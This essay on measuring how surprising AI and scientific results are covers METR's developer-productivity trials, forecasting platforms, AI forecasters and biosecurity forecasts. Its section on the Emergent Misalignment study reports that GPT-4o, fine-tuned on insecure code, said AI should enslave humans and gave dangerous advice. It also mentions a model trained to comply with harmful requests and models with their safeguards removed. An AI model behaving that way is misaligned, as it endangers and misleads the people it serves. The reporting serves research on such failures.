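The practice comes from economics. In 2018 Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a study in which 208 academics predicted how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. In 2019 DellaVigna, Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in the journal *Science* that researchers should collect such forecasts routinely. At the time, according to BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results*, researchers had no common standards for collecting forecasts and no central place to store them. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers describe a study and invite predictions. The Sloan Foundation, which funds the platform, says one benefit is a baseline for measuring how unexpected a finding is.

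Chris Blattman used the Social Science Prediction Platform to survey experts before a ten-year follow-up of a successful anti-violence programme. In his testimonial for the platform, he reports that neither the programme's results nor the forecasts were what his team had expected. A research team can thus be wrong about its colleagues' beliefs as well as about its own experiment, so its impression that a result will surprise everyone can't replace a survey.

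In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the field did not help. A panel of motivated regular forecasters did better than the rest.

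People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) notes that most other research finds the opposite, and attributes the difference to a set of overconfident forecasters who appear in the data repeatedly. Giving confident forecasters more weight would probably make the group's forecast worse, and the experiment's result would then look more surprising than it should.

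This overestimation makes small effects partly predictable, and so less surprising. Suppose forecasters usually predict twice the effect that researchers find. If they predict an improvement of ten points and the experiment finds five, a reader who knew their record would have expected that result. DellaVigna and Vivalt point out that forecasts also affect decisions about an experiment's statistical power. A team that expects too large an effect may recruit too few people to detect the real one.

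Predicting the effect of a treatment seems to be easier than predicting how society will change. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists (86 in the first, 120 in the second) forecast monthly trends in political polarisation, life satisfaction and similar measures. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. In these tournaments, scientists with expertise in the subject did do better than the others.

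### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Most of the AI surprises described so far came from faster progress than people expected, but in the best-documented surprise from an experiment, AI did worse than expected. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025 to test whether AI tools helped experienced programmers work on open-source software. Earlier studies had generally found that AI speeds programmers up, but many of them used artificial tasks. METR used work that the developers had already been planning to do.

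Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks, most of which they expected to take an hour or two. For each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly assigned the task to be done with or without AI, and the developer recorded the time it took. METR also asked experts in economics and in machine learning to predict the overall effect.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Error (percentage points) |
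|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 43 |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 39 |
| "No change" baseline | 0% | 19 |
| Measured result | +19% | |

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Every group had predicted a speedup. A forecast of no effect would have had less than half the error of the developers' forecasts and a third of the error of the experts'. The usual tendency to overestimate treatment effects does not explain this, because halving each forecast would still give a speedup.

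The experts' surprisal depends on how uncertain they were. Suppose an economist expected a 39% reduction and her forecast followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. She would have given a slowdown of 19% or more about a 0.2% chance. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the chance would have been 7%. Asking each expert for a range takes only one or two more questions.

The developers' later estimate is perhaps the most useful number in the table. Even after doing the work themselves, they believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. If METR had relied on interviews, it would have concluded that the tools worked about as well as the developers expected, and nobody would have been surprised. Measuring this surprise required both recording forecasts beforehand and timing the work.

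METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

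Both estimates are probably too low, because developers had come to rely on AI and avoided working without it. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Those who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

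METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much. The returning developers' 18% speedup is close to the 24% that the whole group had forecast for the tools of early 2025. The forecast was about those earlier tools, so the later result doesn't make it right, but it does suggest that someone who expected the speedup to arrive about a year later would have been much less surprised.

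The follow-up also shows that strong expectations can damage the experiment meant to test them. The more certain developers are that AI helps, the harder it is to find any willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and questionnaires as alternatives. In one survey, METR (2026) asks separately about speed and the value of what people produce, and warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

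### The emergent misalignment survey

METR's forecasters knew that the experiment was about speed and only had to guess a number. Forecasts of a result that nobody has thought of are much harder to collect, because asking about the result reveals the possibility. *Emergent Misalignment* offers a partial solution.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. A model trained on secure code gave no such answers,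 and neither did one trained on examples where users requested the same flawed code for a computer security class.

Owain Evans, the senior researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team had trained the model for a different study, on whether AI systems can describe their own behaviour. The model rated itself as poorly aligned, which made Jan Betley curious, so he asked it some unrelated questions. Evans at first suspected that the training had simply broken the model.

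Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list that mixed the real experimental results with other plausible ones, and asked them to judge how surprising each would be. Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) quotes Evans's summary that researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans cited the survey in reply to a reader who thought the result was fairly straightforward. The reader conceded that this was fair but disagreed with those researchers.

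Hiding the real results among invented ones was a good idea. If the team had asked only whether a model trained on insecure code would praise Hitler, respondents could have guessed that there was a reason for such an odd question. If a list had 20 results and only one was real, someone who knew nothing else would give each a 5% chance.

However, the published accounts of the survey support only a rough conclusion. Evans's summary gives neither the number of respondents nor their ratings, and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours he called it "a little survey". The respondents rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so their answers cannot be converted into bits. Any very specific result on such a list will look unlikely, so the ratings of the real results should be compared with those of equally specific invented ones. Vivid examples may also have raised the ratings, since a mention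 of Hitler is more startling than an average misalignment rate. Evans said on AXRP that the team had picked some of the more colourful answers for the paper's figures.

Still, this is better evidence than what experts said afterwards. *Nature* published its version of the paper, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, with the referees' reports. One referee called the leap from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another argued that it was not surprising, because earlier research had found that a single internal direction controls whether a model refuses requests. This referee reasoned that a narrow set of examples could therefore plausibly switch refusal off everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusing harmful requests is different from volunteering harm in answer to harmless ones. Both referees already knew the result, so we cannot tell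 from their disagreement what either would have predicted.

### Was the effect as strong as it looked?

The second referee also doubted the size of the effect. The 20% came from questions the team had selected. On 48 other questions that they had registered in advance, the rate was 5.7% for GPT-4o and, the referee noted, around 3% or less for the other models. A reader of Turner and Soligo's *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* pointed out that GPT-4o's rate on the registered questions was barely higher than the 5.2% for a "jailbroken" version, which the team had trained to comply with harmful requests. If the two behaved alike, the team would have given a new name to a known effect.

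Betley and colleagues answered that they were mainly claiming the effect exists, and that its size varies with the model and the questions. They reported much higher rates on the registered questions for GPT-4.1, a newer model. In other tests, the jailbroken model was much more likely to accept harmful requests than the one trained on insecure code, but it behaved better across a range of alignment tests. Evans added on AXRP that even a thoroughly malicious model could answer a neutral question about dinner guests without showing its malice, so nobody should expect a rate of 100%.

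Turner and Soligo offered a stronger reply by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations instead of code. Up to 40% of answers to the original eight questions were misaligned and 99% were coherent, compared with 6% and 67% for the best open model trained on insecure code. The effect appeared in all nine models they tested, the smallest with only half a billion parameters. The critical reader was not satisfied, because bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than code is. Turner and Soligo thought that recommending the wrong vitamin was still very different from suggesting that a user murder her husband.

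Later replications give some support to both sides. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed the original finding for GPT-4o on all six tests it used, with deception rising by 23.1 percentage points. But insecure code seldom had this effect on open models, and larger models were more susceptible. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with financial advice but found that it depended on superficial features of the data. In their first runs, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct a misaligned model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again.

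These replications change what should count as surprising. A researcher who predicted in early 2025 that insecure code would not corrupt a typical open model would usually have been right. The same prediction about GPT-4o would have been wrong, as would a prediction that no narrow training set could have broad effects. The survey's finding therefore holds for the existence of the effect but provides little evidence about how common or strong it is. It also cannot show whether researchers would now be better at predicting misalignment from a set of training data, which is a more practical task.

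Some people made predictions about the follow-up experiments. After reading the paper, Mowshowitz discussed it with Claude 3.7, which gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, one trained only to predict text. Betley and colleagues did find it in a base model, so the surprisal was only 0.2 bits. People can disagree about whether a forecast came true even when an experiment tests it, and here the second referee objected that Betley and colleagues had posed the questions as a programming exercise, which made the test too similar to the training.

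### AI forecasters as a source of expectations

Obtaining Claude's 85% required almost no resources. If AI forecasts are good enough, researchers could use them to collect a prior expectation for every experiment they run and for the many developments that no tournament covered.

By late 2026, AI systems were very good at forecasting ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts of real events, and in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 questions on topics like elections and wars. The leading systems come from specialised companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. General models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

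In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup and Preseen's AI system came third. The post called this a statistical tie, since luck plays a large part over 50 questions. Two of the spring's ten best humans were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest, as were two of the AI systems from the spring's top ten. The post estimated that the best AI would score about 31 in July on Metaculus's longer-running comparison, against 36 for professional forecasters.

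These systems usually combine a general model with a program that guides it through research. The author asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used subordinate agents, cited 212 sources and gave 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The three forecasts are close, which is reassuring but does not show that any of them is right.

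These forecasts are least reliable about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, so the Navier–Stokes solution had a surprisal of 4.3 bits. Some experts see nothing wrong with the method, because several years of low forecasts may amount to one large shared error. Others suspect that the usual approach of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly does not work for AI. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling the forecasting system to assume fast progress does not help, because the system then raises all its estimates for AI without working out what the assumption implies.

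Analysts who use AI forecasters to measure how surprising AI developments were will therefore tend to overestimate the surprise. It is safer to use one forecaster to compare how surprising two AI developments were, since the forecaster probably underestimated both.

### Replaying the past

An analyst can also use a model to estimate what a well-informed observer would have expected before a past event. She needs a model whose training data ends before the event. She gives it what was public on a particular day, such as news reports, papers and benchmark scores, and asks how likely the event is. She can then add the next month's documents and ask again, which produces a series of probabilities similar to the price history a prediction market would have produced.

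A model's training date limits how far back a researcher can use it to rebuild forecasts. No model trained on data up to 2026 can give a genuine forecast for Steinhardt's 2021 contest. An older model can go further back, but it forecasts less well, so the surprise measured with it may reflect the model's weakness. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal as removing all knowledge of modern events from a capable AI and then testing it on them. Training a new model only on old text would do this, but old text is scarcer and the model would have to be built specially.

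History also has only one outcome for each snapshot, so a single replay can't show whether a forecast of 5% was reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, play it many times and count how often each outcome occurs. They can then compare an AI's forecasts with those frequencies, or change one thing in the saved game to measure its effect. The Institute hopes that what it learns about AI forecasters will carry over to the real world, which is harder to predict.

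Leaked knowledge is the most obvious danger in a replay. If the model has already read about the event, it may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, and the event will look less surprising than it was. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test in which models tried to predict the results of AI safety papers from versions with the results removed. After a reader raised the issue of memorisation, the author admitted reporting the wrong training dates for the models. The author had asked each model whether it recognised the paper, and two had answered yes for one paper, though these were older, weaker models that might have made this up. The author then gave a model only a paper's title to see whether it could name its authors.

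Neither check is conclusive. A model can learn a result without being able to report having learned it, and it can pick up a finding from a discussion that never names the authors. A training cutoff date in the model's documentation is not enough either, because companies often keep training a model after its main training data ends.

The snapshot can also contain information from after its stated date. Someone may have updated a web page since then, or an archived article may include links to later headlines. Search engines rank pages that became popular higher, so a search for work on insecure code will tend to find the paper that later became famous. An analyst who selects the documents by hand may also favour the ones she knows turned out to matter, without noticing.

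### When the question gives away the answer

Even a model with no leaked knowledge can learn something from the question itself. Shortly before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis became public, someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. According to Mowshowitz, Claude said after the proof came out that its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence that a proof might already exist.

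Suppose people are 100 times as likely to ask about such a short window if there is a proof as if there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, Claude's odds should then have risen from about 1 to 2,000 to about 1 to 20, a probability of 4.8%. The surprisal would have fallen from 11.0 bits to 4.4 without any new information about mathematics.

Ignoring this clue was arguably right for measuring surprise, although it was a mistake for making the best forecast. The analyst wants to know how likely the proof seemed to someone who hadn't been prompted, and an answer that takes account of being asked would make the proof look too predictable. But Claude's 0.05% was too low for other reasons. The Metaculus median implied 0.9%, which is 18 times as high, and Mowshowitz thought Claude's confidence was entirely unearned.

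People can make the opposite mistake by searching for predictions after the event, because with enough old posts to search, someone will have named almost any date. Mowshowitz credits a social media user called Myk with naming 21 November 2026 as the date of the proof four months in advance. That was one day off the announcement and the exact day the proof was verified. But the same post predicted that someone would find a flaw in Gödel's famous theorem the following February, and that an AI model would run on a phone the day after. It was a comic story with no probabilities attached.

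The list that Evans's team used suggests a way to avoid leading questions. An analyst can ask the model about dozens of famous problems and many 40-day windows, most of which contain no proof, so that no single question hints at which problem was solved or when. The extra questions also help detect leaked knowledge. If the model's probability for the Riemann hypothesis jumps in the window that contains the proof, and nothing in the snapshot explains the jump, the model has probably seen the answer.

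## Surprise and usefulness

A forecast recorded before an event can be used to measure how unexpected the event was, but not how useful it was. Surprisal depends only on the probability. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance each to an AI system beating the best players of an obscure card game and to one finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease, either event would have a surprisal of 5.6 bits. The other formulas also leave out usefulness. Even Bayesian surprise does not depend on whether someone will ever act on her new beliefs.

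Usefulness therefore needs its own measurements. Revenue shows what customers pay for a product, adoption shows how many people use it and how often, and output shows what they produce with it. News has a different kind of value, which depends on how much it improves somebody's decision.

### A small decision

Suppose a translation agency is thinking of buying an AI tool for $400,000. The tool will save the agency $600,000 if it can handle legal texts and nothing if it can't. Buying makes sense only if the chance that it works is above two thirds. The agency thinks the chance is 50%, so without further news it won't buy.

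| News | Surprisal (bits) | Effect on the decision | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial shows that the tool works | 1.0 | The agency buys | $200,000 |
| A trial shows that the tool doesn't work | 1.0 | None | $0 |
| An AI proves a theorem, which the agency thought 2% likely | 5.6 | None | $0 |

The least expected news is useless to the agency, assuming the theorem provides no information about legal texts. The two trial results have the same surprisal, but only one changes what the agency does.

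The size of a change in belief is no better a guide to usefulness. If weak evidence moved the agency from 1% to 30%, the Bayesian surprise would be 1.1 bits, but the agency still wouldn't buy. A move from 60% to 70% is only 0.03 bits, but it crosses the two-thirds threshold for buying and gives the agency an expected gain of $20,000.

The value of the news can also differ from the value of the tool. An agency that was already 95% sure would have bought the tool without a trial. A successful trial would then have a surprisal of 0.07 bits and be worth nothing, though the tool itself would still earn the agency $200,000.

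### Surprises on capability and on use

The LEAP panel has forecast both what AI can do and how much people use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the coding forecasts below, from a survey in November and December 2025. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* quotes the panel's forecast for work hours. The revenue forecast and the result for work hours come from Todd. The revenue result comes from You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (Epoch AI, 2026).

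| Measure | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $105 billion by August 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% in 2025 (experts) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

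The coding score arrived about five years before the experts' median date. Revenue was early by much less. It stood at $30 billion at the start of 2026, and at the steady growth rate implied by the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion, it would have reached $105 billion around February 2027, about six months after it actually did. However, the coding result rests on very few problems. A reader of the Institute's report pointed out that the test had 15 hard problems, and the new model solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total.

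Generative AI already assisted about 4.1% of US work hours in November 2024, so the experts' forecast for work hours meant they were in effect predicting no growth in 2025.

None of these comparisons can be converted into bits of surprise, because the published figures are medians without the probabilities around them. One forecast of the combined 2025 revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did include a range. In one snapshot of Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), seven forecasters had a median of $15.7 billion, almost the same as the AI Digest median, with a 25th percentile of $8.7 billion and a 75th percentile of $29.8 billion. The companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $30.4 billion, nearly twice the AI Digest median and just above the Metaculus forecasters' 75th percentile. The Metaculus forecasters had therefore given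 revenue at least that high a chance of nearly one in four, which corresponds to about 2 bits of surprise.

The companies may have been surprised too. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, and that Anthropic projected four times or less. If those multiples refer to annualised revenue, the two plans add up to about $82 billion at the end of the year. OpenAI's $40 billion in August was roughly on course for its plan, while Anthropic's $65 billion was already nearly double its year-end projection. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, gave the leading company only $38 billion in September 2026.

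Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the two companies had not yet earned $100 billion in any 12-month period. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. This accounting difference probably explains little of the surprise, since forecasters were predicting the published figures.

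Revenue is evidence of usefulness because customers are spending their own money, almost $10 billion a month by You and Bye's figures. But customers can misjudge what they are buying, as the programmers in METR's trial did when they thought AI had saved them time. Revenue also excludes any benefit people get from free versions. And it can rise because more people start using existing models, not only because the models improve, so a revenue surprise may be weak evidence about capability.

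The forecasters could underestimate revenue and still be right about GDP, because $105 billion is only about a thousandth of the world economy. Few people were surprised that the economy as a whole showed no large effect, but this is the most important row in the table for anyone asking how far AI has raised living standards.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI's reviewer of the AI Digest survey thought its results largely supported him, with revenue as a possible exception. The later LEAP results strengthen the case for that exception. AI-assisted work hours also grew more than expected, though they don't measure output.

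Forecasters can record importance separately from probability. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts assigned probabilities to the levels of importance AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on average, they gave 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level above agriculture, which covers changes like the rise of humans. That leaves 30% for the level of credit cards or lower. An outcome in that lowest group would have a surprisal of 1.7 bits, compared with 1.5 for the level of electricity, so the less important outcome would be slightly more surprising.

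### Choosing hypotheses by surprise

Some researchers use surprise to decide what to investigate. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at the research institute Ai2 and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A user gives the system a dataset but no question, and AI agents propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data and interpret the result.

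To measure surprise, the system asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. If k of the first n answers are "true", the model's starting belief is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities:

old belief = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The system adds the second set of answers to the same counts to get the new belief, then calculates the Bayesian surprise between the old and new beliefs. It classifies a hypothesis as surprising only if the average belief crosses 50%.

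Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before it is given the result and three times out of 30 afterwards. Its average belief falls from 78% to 45%, so the hypothesis counts as surprising, with a Bayesian surprise of 10.9 bits. With only ten answers before and ten after, in the same proportions, the Bayesian surprise would have been 3.5 bits. The number of bits therefore depends on the number of answers collected as well as on how much the model's belief changes. The yes-or-no count is less sensitive to the number of answers.

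The system spends more of its effort on lines of inquiry that have already produced surprises, but still tries neglected ones. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked people to rate hypotheses from four versions of the search. One version used Bayesian surprise. The other three asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and favoured the hypotheses with the most "yes" answers.

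| What the search favoured | Share that surprised people | Average usefulness rating (0–1) | Average interest rating (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Model says "surprising" | 11% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Model says "interesting" | 15% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Model says "useful" | 21% | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The share of hypotheses that surprised people varied sixfold between the versions, while the usefulness ratings differed by only two hundredths. Searching for surprise therefore produced more surprising findings, but raters found them about equally useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search.

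The ratings are also a weak test of usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues recruited the raters online and required a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, but not expertise in the dataset's field. The typical rater spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The survey asked whether knowing the answer *could* be useful, which is true of most questions a scientist might ask, so consistently high ratings are unsurprising.

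Some of the system's surprises were repeats, because it judged each hypothesis by the model's original beliefs even when earlier discoveries in the same search had made the result predictable. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. This removed 53.5% of the original surprises but added new ones equal to 16% of the original number, a net drop of about 37%. Human experts found less repetition, judging that earlier findings bore substantially on 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

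Unsurprising findings can also be useful. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* reports that the system confirmed several things a cancer research team already expected, such as the importance of immune activity in melanoma. This made the team more confident in the system, and they are now testing its less expected suggestions. In another case, an economist learned that authors with doctorates edited AI-written abstracts more heavily than other authors did. She had not been looking for this effect and later confirmed it independently. Ai2 chose these examples to promote its own tool, so they show that expected and unexpected findings can both be useful, but not how often they are.

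### Unusual papers and citations

Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because of evidence that it predicts scientific impact. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) analysed millions of biomedical papers, physics papers and US patents. They trained a model on earlier work to predict which keywords would appear together in a paper and which journals it would cite together. A paper's surprisal is high if the model assigned a low probability to its combination of keywords or journals.

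Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and journals were among the most cited 10% of their year, about five times the rate for papers in general. The most surprising patents were only twice as likely as a random patent to be among the most cited 10%.

The link between surprise and worth depends on how worth is measured. Nobel Prize-winning papers had unusual keywords but cited less surprising combinations of journals than average. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees belong to particular disciplines and undervalue work that crosses between them. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* warns that citation counts also depend on the field and on social factors, and don't fully capture a paper's originality or its relevance to technology and medicine.

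Shi and Evans could study only published work, and this may account for much of the association between surprise and impact. Suppose researchers write 1,000 unusual papers, 50 of them excellent, and 1,000 ordinary papers, 80 of them excellent. Reviewers distrust unusual work, so they accept only 100 of the unusual papers but 800 of the ordinary ones, including every excellent paper in both groups. Half of the published unusual papers are then excellent, compared with a tenth of the published ordinary ones, although unusual papers were less likely to be excellent before review. Shi and Evans themselves expect that the link between surprise and impact depends on the scepticism that unusual papers face.

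Their surprisal also differs from AutoDiscovery's because it measures how unusual a paper's topics and sources are, not how unexpected its result is. A paper can report an expected or an unexpected result whether its combination of keywords and fields is ordinary or unusual. The citation evidence therefore gives only indirect support for searching for surprising results.

### What the Riemann proof is worth

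Almost everyone agrees that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came much earlier than forecast, but mathematicians disagree about its worth. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge collects several of their reactions. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said the announcement was of "historic significance". James Maynard, a Fields medalist, said the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

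Others object that nobody understands the proof yet. Alpöge tried to turn the 17 million lines of code into a readable proof, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering.

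These people value different things. Knowing that the hypothesis is true has little immediate use, because mathematicians had assumed it for decades. The main effect is that results which depended on it are no longer conditional. An explanation of why it is true could be much more useful. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's impression is that Claude mostly combined existing mathematics, though Alpöge says that one of the main ideas was new. Nobody can tell how much of the argument will be useful elsewhere until others can follow it.

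The proof may affect decisions outside mathematics sooner. Hannah Fry, quoted in The Week, asks how universities will justify paying for mathematics departments if AI can advance the subject faster and more cheaply. Her question would arise even if the theorem had no applications, because it depends on what AI can do. The Clay Institute wrote the rules for its $1 million prize before anyone expected AI to solve the problems, and Bridson says it has not yet decided whether to pay.

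## Surprise and safety

Surprisal predicts danger as poorly as it predicts usefulness. Some expected AI developments have been dangerous and others harmless, and the same is true of unexpected ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless or reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level for its models rose from low to medium (forecast: 60% likely) | The best FrontierMath score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025 (forecast: 40%) |
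| Unexpected | AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test by April 2025 (forecast: after 2030) | 5.2% of novices with AI help completed three laboratory tasks (forecast: 27%) |

Both expected cases come from the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed. OpenAI's risk level is a judgment of what its models could help people do, not a count of actual harm, but forecasters had at least recorded a probability for it. A harm that people have predicted for years can score even lower than the 0.7 bits for the rise in OpenAI's risk level. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented. For anyone who had thought such crimes 95% likely, the surprisal would be 0.07 bits, however much money the victims lost.

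The surprisal of a disaster falls as the danger grows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, so such an epidemic would score 8.4 bits. Assuming AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, their median estimate was five times as high, at 1.5%, and the epidemic would score only 6.1 bits. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

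The reassuring surprise comes from the same field and nearly the same time. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, such as assembling pieces of DNA. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Some of the models had their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 forecasters expected.

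| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group's result corresponds to about four successes among 77 people. If the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, so few successes would have occurred only about 0.4% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even for the error of the superforecasters, who were the most accurate group.

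Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the Bayesian surprise of that change is only 0.0003 bits.

### Surprise as evidence of poor understanding

A long series of surprises may show that developers don't understand what they are building, though no single surprise shows that AI is dangerous. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI abilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so safety measures lag. The virology test shows how this could happen. The experts estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25%. Two precautions would lower it to 0.4%: stopping users from tricking models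 into ignoring their safeguards, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A government that trusted the forecasts might have planned to introduce screening by 2030, but AI passed the troubleshooting test about five years before that.

When an ability arrives earlier than forecast, there is also less time to gather evidence about it, which worsens what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

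Repeated surprise also weakens a developer's safety assurances. Suppose a developer predicts a model's score on a test of dangerous behaviour, and the model is unsafe if it scores more than three standard deviations above the prediction. If the developer's prediction errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that is 0.13%. If past surprises show that the errors are typically twice as large as the developer thought, the chance is 6.7%, about 50 times as high.

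Surprises can also be favourable, as in the laboratory trial, but this only partly answers the argument. Large errors in either direction are a reason to widen the range of predicted outcomes, and a wider range includes more bad ones. However, if a developer's models consistently turn out safer than it predicted, it should also lower its next estimate of the danger.

A stronger reply is that the surprises must concern what the developer is vouching for. Large errors in forecasting mathematics scores are a reason to distrust such forecasts, but they may reveal little about how a model will behave. In biology, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test but overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. In the 2021 Hypermind contest, mathematics scores were far above the forecasts, while resistance to deliberately altered images was slightly below them. That shortfall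 was bad news for safety, but nobody could have inferred it from the mathematics scores.

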